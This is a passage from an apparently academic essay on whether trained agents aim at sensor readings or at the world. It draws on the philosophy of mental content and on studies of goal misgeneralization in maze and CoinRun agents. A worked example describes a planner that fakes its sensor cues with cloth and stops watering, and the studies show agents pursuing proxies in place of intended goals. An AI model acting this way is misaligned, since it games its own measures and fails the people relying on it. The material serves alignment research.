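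Demski argued more generally in 2020 that preferences need not begin with a utility for each complete state of the world. No real agent has such complete descriptions in mind. Also, no program could calculate certain reasonable preferences from a record of the world as it unfolds. Suppose someone cares only that a certain button gets pressed at some time in an endless future. If nobody has pressed it yet, no finite record can show that nobody ever will, so no program reading the record can ever output "never". The person can still judge that some plans make a press more likely.

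Demski favoured a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which probabilities and values attach to events, such as "the bed is wet". If $A$ and $B$ can't both happen, the value of "$A$ or $B$" is the average of their values, weighted by probability:

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose "wet with a high reading" has probability 0.6 and value 10, and "wet with a low reading" has probability 0.2 and value 6. The value of "wet" is then $(6 + 1.2)/0.8 = 9$. We could divide each event further, by the weather or the colour of the hose, but the robot never has to divide them into complete worlds.

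The two-way division still holds after this change, in a modified form. With everything else held fixed, O values "wet with a high reading" and "dry with a high reading" equally, because only the reading matters to it. W values "wet with a high reading" and "wet with a low reading" equally. The robot in the numerical example cares about wetness but also gives some weight to the reading. All three assign values to events, so we can ask which events matter to them. H assigns no values to events, so we can't ask this about H.

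The middle case therefore threatens the division less than H does. It makes "the state of the world" harder to define, but it keeps the assumption that the agent scores outcomes. Whether a score on an internal variable concerns the world depends on what makes that variable represent one thing rather than another.

### Innate drives and deliberate choice

Some of the strongest criticism of shard theory concerns its account of people. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that it gives genes too small a role. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that is associated with genetic differences. Miller cited an analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49, and he put the figure for political values at about 40%. He also noted that heritability often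 rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He read shard theory as saying that genes set up a few simple drives and experience shapes the rest, which he thought implied that heritability should fall with age.

Pope replied that he had already expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Genes can give people different reward circuits, and those circuits keep shaping what people learn throughout their lives. He compared this to an artificial agent, which acts at random when training starts and reflects its reward function more and more as training continues. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes added that innate rewards change with age. For example, sex drive increases at puberty.

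These are good answers to the argument from heritability, since heritability figures don't measure how genes have their effects. Pope's further argument, that the genome is too small to specify most of the brain's content, is weaker, because a short program can generate a large structure. The replies also don't fully answer Miller's complaint that evolution may have shaped specific abilities, such as recognising relatives, and that shard theory makes little use of what biologists know about them. Turner said that the mechanism of reinforcement doesn't depend on a mostly random starting point, though he would trust the rest of the analysis less without one. The objection matters less for artificial networks, since engineers know how a network starts out. But a network that has already learned from text starts reinforcement with a great deal already in place, much as Miller thinks children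 do.

Seth Herd, who worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, made a different criticism. He thought shard theory was right about how networks learn from reinforcement but wrong in important ways about how people learn. It describes habits better than deliberate choices. Someone on a diet may reach for juice without thinking, then remember the diet and drink water. People also base many long-term plans on things others have told them, which their own rewards never reinforced. Herd expected developers of more general AI systems to add such abilities, so a theory of habits would explain less and less of what those systems do.

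A defender can answer that the shards that influence plans were meant to cover such cases. A concern for health can lead someone to take a route that avoids the sweet shop, so that the sight of sweets never triggers the habit of buying them. Diets also fail often, as we would expect if deliberate plans compete with habits and don't simply overrule them. But Turner acknowledged that the theory lacks a worked-out account of how conflicts between shards get resolved or how shards take part in reflective planning. *Shard Theory* mentions another gap. People get better with age at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment, and crude reward circuits should have no access to that kind of understanding.

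## Does a heuristic tied to an internal feature collapse into one of the two kinds?

Robot H sprays when its network detects pale soil and a hose in reach. Defenders of the two-way division can argue that this rule amounts to a goal about observations or to a goal about the world.

The input objection is that H must have an observation-directed goal, because the network computes its features from the history, so $z_t = f(h_t)$ for some function $f$. If two courses of events give H the same observations, its features and actions are the same in both, even if the world is different.

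The usefulness objection is that H has a world-directed goal. Training strengthened the response to pale soil only because pale soil was dry and watering it helped. On this view, H aims to water dry soil and sometimes makes mistakes, as W would if its camera and its probe both misled it.

As it stands, the input objection also applies to W, because W's estimate of the soil's moisture is also a function of $h_t$. To distinguish the two robots, the objector has to claim that H's feature represents something about the picture, while W's estimate represents something about the soil. The usefulness objection also depends on what H's feature represents. Philosophers have argued about this kind of question for decades, often using frogs as an example.

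### What does a frog's detector represent?

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. These are usually insects, but it will also snap at a pellet. The state of its visual system that triggers the snap might represent a pattern on the retina, a small dark moving thing, or food.

Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, separates two problems. The distality problem is to explain why the state is about an object in the world rather than about the retina, which is closer to the brain in the causal chain. The "vertical" problem is to determine which of the object's properties the state represents, assuming it is about the object.

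For H, the corresponding candidates are a pattern of pixels, pale soil and dry soil. The input objection is right only if the answer is the pattern of pixels, and the usefulness objection is right only if it is dry soil. If the answer is pale soil, neither is right, because the soil's colour is a fact about the world but isn't what made the response useful.

In Fred Dretske's information-based theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a state indicates a condition if, given certain background conditions, the state occurs only when that condition holds. The state represents the condition if its function is to indicate it. A state can therefore misrepresent, because things don't always perform their functions.

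Dretske tested the idea on a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it down towards sediment with little oxygen. A person with a bar magnet can lead it upwards to its death. The magnets have then misrepresented something if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that nothing determines which function they have, because the bacterium has only one way of detecting where to go. The same problem arises for H if colour is its only cue.

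It is easier to argue that an internal state is about the world when an animal can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson describes a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Either can produce the same internal state, so the state isn't specifically about the image or the sound. Dretske answered the objection that it represents "this image or that sound" by pointing out that the rat can learn new signs, such as a smell, so no fixed list of stimuli matches what the state responds to over time. Garson defends this answer, though other philosophers dispute it. The answer is harder to apply to a network that stops learning when training ends, because the list of stimuli it responds to is fixed from then on.

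Other theories appeal to biological function. Karen Neander asked what evolution selected a visual system to respond to. Evolution selected the frog's visual system to respond to light from prey, but only as a means of responding to the prey, so the visual state this light produces is about the prey, not the light. Neander also held that the state represents the prey as small, dark and moving rather than as nutritious, because the frog's eyes and brain are not sensitive to nutritional value.

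That suggests "pale soil" for H, but a thought experiment by Peter Schulte, which Garson describes, suggests otherwise. Suppose that insects turn red when they eat potassium, and that toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. The toad responds to potassium by responding to redness, so Neander's rule implies that its state represents potassium. In H's case, soil likewise turns pale because it dries, so the rule implies that the feature represents dry soil.

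*Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) therefore offers a different rule. A state represents an external object only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Such a mechanism keeps the state the same while the sensory input varies a great deal. White paper, for example, looks white both in daylight and in a dim room. If several external causes qualify, we choose the least disjunctive and then the most immediate. This rule gives "pale soil" for H, provided its network recognises pale soil in both sun and shade. If the feature only measured the brightness of certain pixels, the input objection would be right about what it represents. Some agents trained in mazes do rely on a feature this crude, a single colour channel of the image. Garson objects that the preference for less disjunctive causes is ad hoc, and prefers Dretske's solution.

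Ruth Millikan pays more attention to the mechanism that uses the state. Evolution preserved the frog's prey-catching mechanism because it fed frogs when there was food where the tongue struck. On her theory, the state therefore represents food.

Paul Pietroski objects with an example about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation makes them respond to red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents a place without snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts that the state represents a place without snorf, and could similarly say that when H sprays pale, soaked sand, it mistakes the sand for dry soil.

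*How Frogs See the World* proposes judging such disputes by whether the content a theory assigns fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour. It argues that "frog food" does not fit. By that standard, "pale soil" is the better answer for H, because it explains why H sprays both dry soil and soaked sand.

Millikan's theory is also harder to apply to H than to frogs. Food itself helped the frog's ancestors survive, but H's reward came from the probe, and wet soil affected learning only by producing a high reading. The function of spraying could therefore be to wet the soil or to raise the reading, so the theory doesn't break the tie between W and O.

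Daniel Dennett would ask which beliefs and desires best make sense of what H does. He denies that any hidden fact decides between two descriptions that do this equally well. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees that there is no such fact but thinks behaviour constrains our descriptions more tightly than Dennett allows. In the training garden, "it detects pale soil" and "it detects dry soil" predict H's actions equally well, so Dennett can accept either. On the soaked sand, only "pale soil" predicts that H will spray.

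The theories give different answers about H, but they clearly support the input objection only if the feature is close to the raw image. The usefulness objection has stronger support, at least from Millikan's theory and Neander's rule. However, neither theory covers how easily the link between pale and dry can break, which is what matters for predicting what H will do outside its training garden.

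### One cue or several

*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) describes the simplest control system in the work of Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology. It is a detection system, which ties one response to one cue. For example, a cockroach runs away when hairs near its rear end detect a gust of air. Such systems need few resources and work well when the cue reliably accompanies the thing that matters. But they are easy to exploit. Some predators lure fireflies by copying the flashes of a mate.

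An agent that tracks something robustly combines several cues. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and a warbler decides whether to reject an egg based on the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest recently. The warbler may therefore still reject a cuckoo egg that matches its own eggs only in colour.

We can turn this contrast into a graded measure. List $N$ disturbances, each of which breaks the link between moisture and at least one cue. Under each disturbance, check the feature once with wet soil and once with dry soil. The tracking score is the share of disturbances under which the feature is right both times:

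$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,z \text{ matches } m \text{ under disturbance } d\,\right].$$

Here $z$ is the feature, $m$ is whether the soil is wet or dry, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose one version of H uses only colour. Another uses colour, the probe and a scale under the bed, and treats the soil as dry when at least two of the three cues indicate that it is. The list below has 20 disturbances, and all the numbers are invented. Disturbances that affect both colour and the probe make them wrong in the same direction, as when someone spreads a layer of dry sand over a wet bed.

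| What the disturbance affects | Number | One cue | Three cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 8 | fails | tracks |
| Probe only | 5 | tracks | tracks |
| Scale only | 4 | tracks | tracks |
| Colour and probe together | 3 | fails | fails |
| **Tracking score** | **20** | **9/20 = 45%** | **17/20 = 85%** |

The one-cue feature matches the colour of the soil in the picture under all 20 disturbances. The three-cue feature matches the colour under only 12 (60%), because it goes against the colour whenever colour alone is misleading. It matches the probe under 75% of the disturbances and the scale under 65%. It therefore follows moisture better than it follows any single cue, which is a good reason to describe it as detecting dry soil.

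The score depends largely on the cues being independent. If all three came from the camera, a dirty lens could spoil them together. The score also depends on which disturbances we count. If we counted only faults in the probe and the scale, the colour-only feature would score 100%. A score therefore means little unless we know which disturbances it covers and why they matter.

Someone who accepts the input objection can point out that the three-cue feature matches "at least two of these three cues point to dry soil" under every disturbance, because the network computes it that way. This is the disjunction Dretske worried about, and a high tracking score doesn't remove it. But the description in terms of cues gets longer with each new cue, while "dry soil" stays short and becomes more accurate.

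### Tracking a thing and trying to change it

Suppose we give H the three-cue feature, or even W's estimate of moisture, without changing its rule. H will detect dry soil much better, but it will still do nothing about a locked gate.

Both objections rely on a hasty inference from what a feature represents to what the robot is trying to bring about. A robot can have a feature that represents dry soil without trying to make the soil wet. O may also know exactly how wet the soil is and use that knowledge only to get a high reading.

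Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, distinguishes what an animal's drive aims at from the internal mechanism that turns it on and off. For example, hormones regulate the male sex drive, but its aim is to impregnate a female, not to lower a hormone level. Likewise, even if a pattern of pixels switches on H's spraying, it doesn't follow that H is trying to change the pixels.

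Papineau also describes a way to tell whether an animal acts for an outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it has learned only to connect the bell with pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry, but if it has also learned that pressing brings food, it will press only when it wants food. H resembles the rat that presses even when it isn't hungry. When the soil turns dark, H stops only because its trigger has gone, though this can look like satisfaction. It would never stop on sand that stays pale when wet.

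Responding to the same thing in several ways doesn't show that an agent acts for an outcome either. In Sterelny's example, a vervet monkey that recognises an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. Papineau notes that the monkey might instead be detecting "eagle close by" and "eagle far away", each tied to its own response, and a collection of heuristics could work the same way. He suggests looking for a single representation that serves different motives, as when an animal uses the sight of a fruit tree to find shade when it is hot and food when it is hungry.

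Defenders of the usefulness objection can answer that a response may have an aim without planning. In Papineau's own theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. If we extend this to H's heuristic, its aim might be wet soil. But spraying has a chain of effects: water leaves the hose, the soil gets wet, the reading rises and reward arrives. Papineau proposed a rule for picking out the most immediate relevant effect, but philosophers disagree about whether it fully works even for a desire for food. Settling on wet soil would explain why training strengthened the response, but H would still spray soaked sand.

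Nicholas Shea's theory also allows for degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory says a system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this standard, but one that also responds to light just meets it. H would produce wet soil more robustly if it had more cues and more ways of getting water. Robustness in this sense measures what H reliably brings about, and it could increase a great deal without H ever comparing two futures.

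Sterelny also treats tracking and preference as separate. He argues that animals need elaborate ways to track the outside world because its signals can be misleading, but that signals from their own bodies are usually reliable, so simple drives can often take the place of preferences. Spurrett replies that internal signals have limits too, and that an animal with belief-like states could benefit from tracking the value of different outcomes. If he is right, sophisticated tracking may tend to come with preferences, but one can still exist without the other.

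### Do goals shape the features themselves?

Aronowitz claims that part of what people value lies in how they divide up possibilities. This challenges the assumption made so far that features are neutral detectors, which a goal may or may not use. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist, but still plans her meals by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that Masha is ambivalent, because some of her old values survive in the way she sets out her choices. Aronowitz contrasts Masha with an artificial agent whose designer picks the division that best serves a fixed reward, so the division adds no value of its own.

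H's division of soil into pale and dark is closer to the artificial case, because training shaped it to bring reward. We can therefore learn something from it about what training favoured. But Masha's categories influence which options she compares, while H's lead straight to an action. So H's features could partly reflect the training goal even if H doesn't have that goal.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, derive an agent's states from its goal, reversing the usual order. They define a goal as a ranking of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. (Strictly, the goal ranks probability distributions over experiences.) Two experiences belong to the same state if the agent ranks them equally.

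They applied this to rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar water. One well gave a larger amount or a shorter wait. Amir and colleagues fitted each rat with a goal of the form

$$g(h) = \beta_1(N_{\text{big}} - N_{\text{small}}) + \beta_2(N_{\text{short}} - N_{\text{long}}) + \beta_3(N_{\text{right}} - N_{\text{left}}),$$

where each $N$ counts how often something happened in the experience $h$, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The weights for large amounts and short waits were significantly greater than those for simulated rats that chose at random. The weight for the right-hand side was not.

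The framework defines every goal over experiences from the start, so this doesn't show that rats care about experiences and not about sugar water. It also doesn't explain H's features by a goal that H has. An agent that ranks nothing would have only one state in this framework, yet H distinguishes pale soil from dark. The training process's goal shaped this distinction. If we fitted a goal to H's behaviour in training, we could easily get one that resembles O's, because behaviour there can't separate the two.

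### What remains of the division

The tracking measure matters more for an agent that plans. Suppose a planner scores each future by the number of steps at which its feature indicates wet soil. Over ten steps, watering the bed scores 7, as before. Suppose also that the planner can fake any cue, for example by laying dark cloth over the soil, and that each fake takes two steps.

If the planner uses only colour, faking the colour gives a score of 8, so the planner uses the cloth. If it uses three cues, it has to fake two of them, which takes four steps and leaves a score of 6, so it waters the bed instead. W would water the bed in both cases, because it predicts that the soil under the cloth will stay dry.

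Both planners that score the feature have observation-directed goals by the original definition, because their scores depend only on sensor readings. But the one with three cues acts like W in more situations. If each fake took only one step, this planner would fake two cues to score 8 and would stop watering. So a high score against accidental disturbances doesn't guarantee good behaviour once the planner can choose the disturbances.

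So the two-way division remains exact for an agent that scores futures, although its effect on behaviour varies in degree. H's feature can also track the soil more or less well, but that places only the feature on a scale between picture and world. However well the feature tracks the soil, H doesn't score futures, so the division has nothing in H to classify.

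## What have agents trained in mazes been found to pursue?

W, O and H are invented robots, and nothing so far shows that training produces anything like them. The best-studied real cases are small neural networks trained to move around simple video games. Researchers train a network on levels where two things always go together, then separate them and see which one the network heads for.

### Coins, cheese and keys

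Langosco and colleagues provided the original cases by modifying Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Their networks received only the screen's pixels as input. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

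The agent didn't ignore the coin completely. It reached the coin slightly more often than Langosco and colleagues calculated an agent would by accident if the coin were invisible. An agent trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels did far better. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

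The goal of an agent that goes to the end of the level could be to reach the wall or just to keep moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going.

The method that trained this agent also trains a "critic", a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them. The agent's actions didn't follow these estimates, so anyone who inferred its goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

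Three more experiments used mazes:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Spreading the cheese over a larger region in training helped, but the mouse went on using location as a guide until the region was quite large.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials).
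- An agent got reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the proportions were reversed, the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.

These results show that agents can competently pursue proxies, but they are weaker evidence about what form that pursuit takes. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, and they propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. The test compares the explanation that the agent was trying to reach a particular square with the explanation that it was following an arbitrary rule for moving. In a small grid, it gave a path to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and a path where the agent got stuck a probability of 0.07. But the calculation uses only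 the path, so a heuristic like H's that produced the same path would also get 0.9999.

### One network in five thousand mazes

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the neural network controlling one of these mice in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained the mouse with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of each maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

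Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether features of the maze could predict which. They looked at the "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. After discarding mazes that had no such square and mazes with the cheese in its old region, they had 5,239 runs. Their statistical model used three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
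- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each of the three distances increased.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues, as shard theory would predict. But a single fixed goal could also make the mouse switch destinations. Suppose the mouse values the cheese at $a$ and the corner at $b$, and discounts both by the number of steps it takes to get there. It should choose the cheese whenever

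$$a\,\gamma^{d_c} > b\,\gamma^{d_k},$$

where $d_c$ is the number of steps to the cheese and $d_k$ the number of steps to the corner. This mouse would also go to the cheese when it was close and to the corner when it wasn't.

The data count against this explanation. First, the mouse's choices should depend as much on its distance from the corner as on its distance from the cheese. Yet the number of steps from the decision square to the corner predicted its choices slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues tested this distance only on its own, though, and it might have helped in combination with others. Second, straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that counts steps, since it can't walk through walls. Yet straight-line distance to the cheese still helped to predict the mouse's choices when the number of steps was held fixed. The mouse seems to have a heuristic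 that switches on when the cheese appears nearby on the screen.

This second finding is weak, however. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered the model's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to networks trained with cheese regions of 13 sizes, from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. More steps to the cheese always made the mouse less likely to go there, but the straight-line distance had no effect in three of the networks and the opposite effect in one. The cheese's distance from the corner was the most useful of the three features, and leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%. The mouse was more attracted to cheese that was close to where cheese had been in training.

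Mini and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese. About halfway through its calculation, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that works as a rough map of the screen. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 whose values were high where the cheese was.

To check that the mouse used these channels, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap shouldn't change the mouse's decision when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the decision mostly, but not entirely, through the location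 of the cheese.

A test on every square of 30 mazes gave a less clear result. Swapping in channels from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place.

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 values at this stage of the network to +5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place in the maze. The mouse often went to that place and ignored the real cheese.

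This control was only partial. The researchers removed the cheese and measured the probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square, averaging over the path and then over all the squares. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step of a ten-step path had these probabilities, the mouse would walk straight to the target only about 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

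The mouse's attractions to the cheese and to the corner also seem partly separate. The researchers recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze. When they subtracted this change, the mouse usually behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. They recorded a similar change for the corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there. Making both changes at once produced both effects, with little interference.

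This is good evidence that an intermediate feature steers the mouse, and moderate evidence that the context determines how much. But it doesn't show whether the mouse's goal is cheese or the picture of cheese, because editing a feature can change behaviour under either goal. If we lowered W's internal estimate of moisture, W would water a bed that was already wet, even though its goal is wet soil. O would also act on a false estimate if it used the estimate to predict the reading.

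### Colour, shape and the random seed

The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line seemed to care more about colour than shape. To investigate why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

They first found a problem with the original comparison. The game shrinks its picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. So they redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, where an agent can always reach one object without stepping on the other.

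They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The only difference between the agents was the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the levels it trains on. Most of the agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line. (An agent can step on one object by accident on its way to the other, which happened about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore counted 80% as a full preference.)

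The explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. A picture reaches them as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. Training rewards both equally. On a black background, what the agent can see in later tests depends on which grid it uses:

| The agent finds objects in | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
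|---|---|---|
| The red grid | sees both | sees only the gem |
| The green grid | sees only the gem | sees both |

An agent that uses the green grid goes for the gem when the other object is a red line, because it can't see the line. When the line is green, the agent can see both objects and goes for the line, which has the familiar shape. The same agent can therefore seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other.

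If this is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and found this relationship, with one preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the other ($R^2$ = 0.56). They had expected a stronger relationship, and some agents clearly didn't fit it. One preferred a green line to a red line but a red line to a yellow gem, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the shape.

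They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both test objects were pure red, green or blue lines. The seed alone produced both outliers.

This is the clearest evidence of pursuit tied to a feature. Many agents of this kind respond to brightness in the green grid and have no feature for "yellow", although people who watched the original agent would say that it liked yellow things. Brightness in one grid is about as close to the raw input as a feature can get, so the input objection is correct about what the feature represents in these agents. But this doesn't show that they are trying to produce a bright patch in the green grid, just as H's response to pale pixels doesn't show that H wants to change the pixels.

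Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything more general. The results also make it risky to generalise from a single network, such as the one Mini and colleagues analysed, because another network with the same training but a different seed might work differently.

### Choosing between pairs of objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents' choices in new situations are fairly orderly, even though a random seed can change what an agent pursues. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object.

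The main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. Brown and Young trained another 190 with irrelevant objects in some of the training mazes. They then tested each of the 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained to find, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

To see whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave each object $A$ a score $V_A$ and assumed that

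$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(V_A - V_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

This assumption is strong because it lets us predict one choice from others. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The scores of the cross and the diamond must then differ by about 2, so the agent should choose the cross over the diamond 88% of the time.

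Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of pairs, averaged over all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This excludes pairs where the agent had almost no preference. Training did not require such consistency, since most of the agents had never had to choose between two goals.

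A simple heuristic would produce the same pattern even if the agents, like H, didn't rank outcomes. Suppose an agent has a single detector that responds strongly to red crosses, less strongly to blue crosses and weakly to red rings, and it walks towards whatever produces the strongest response. Its choices will be consistent because the strengths of the responses are numbers, which can be ordered. The agent doesn't need to predict or compare any futures. So we should expect coherent preferences between objects even from one heuristic with a graded trigger, although some people treat such preferences as a sign that an agent's goals have merged.

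The scores show that preferences depend on the agent's history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the original gem experiment, and crosses mattered most. Early preferences also persisted. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

Values learned early could also keep an agent from learning later ones. An agent that learned to find a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before but barely came to value crosses. Reversing the order of the training stages could change the agent's final preferences a lot when the two goals shared a feature, but made little difference when they shared none.

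Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers, $w$, in place of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. The value of an object with features $\phi$ is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

and the agent reaches the object with probability $\sigma(v)$ when nothing else is available. The matrix $S$ is the same for every agent. It describes how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of others.

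The model simulates training by changing $w$ until the value of the training goal reaches a fixed target, $1/\tau$. If the maze contains only the goal, a full stage of training changes $w$ to

$$w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi.$$

The numerator is the gap between the target and the object's current value. Training closes this gap by raising the values of the object's features. If some of those features are already valuable, the gap is small and the other features gain little value.

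Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the target is about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the object. To see how blocking works, suppose for simplicity that all features gain value equally fast, don't affect one another and start at zero. The values are then:

| Feature | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.72 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
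| Diamond | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Red is already worth 0.72 when the second stage begins, so a red cross is halfway to the target. Red and the cross share the remaining 0.72 equally, which leaves the cross with half the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond keeps all its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Psychologists have described a similar effect in animals, which learn little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the food.

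The model fits well for something so simple. Brown and Young measured its error by how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.092 for the best possible set of scores fitted to each agent separately. The model closes about 79% of the gap between those two comparison errors. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance.

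However, a version that ignored the order of the stages closed about 78% of the gap, so order matters little for most of the agents' choices. A version that considered only the last stage closed 59%. The history matters, but mostly through which features the agent trained on at some point.

The idea that features share credit resembles the account of how a taste of juice becomes a habit. The model's value for an object is a sum of contributions from its features, much like the earlier formula's sum over heuristics. The evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Each agent also had only one random seed, though Brown and Young argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is reasonable for the averages, but less so for the case studies of single agents, given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents.

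### Training levels that separate goal from proxy

Agents learn proxies when training never separates them from the goal, so one remedy is to add levels that separate the two. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how many such levels an agent needs. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy does badly at the true goal in that level. If the goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach a corner, most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing.

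Ordinary training, which aims for a high average reward, can leave a proxy goal in place when few levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may stop at that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

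Their alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy in a given level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return. An opponent chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent always goes to the corner, the opponent will move the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum also does nearly as well as possible at the true goal under any mix of levels.

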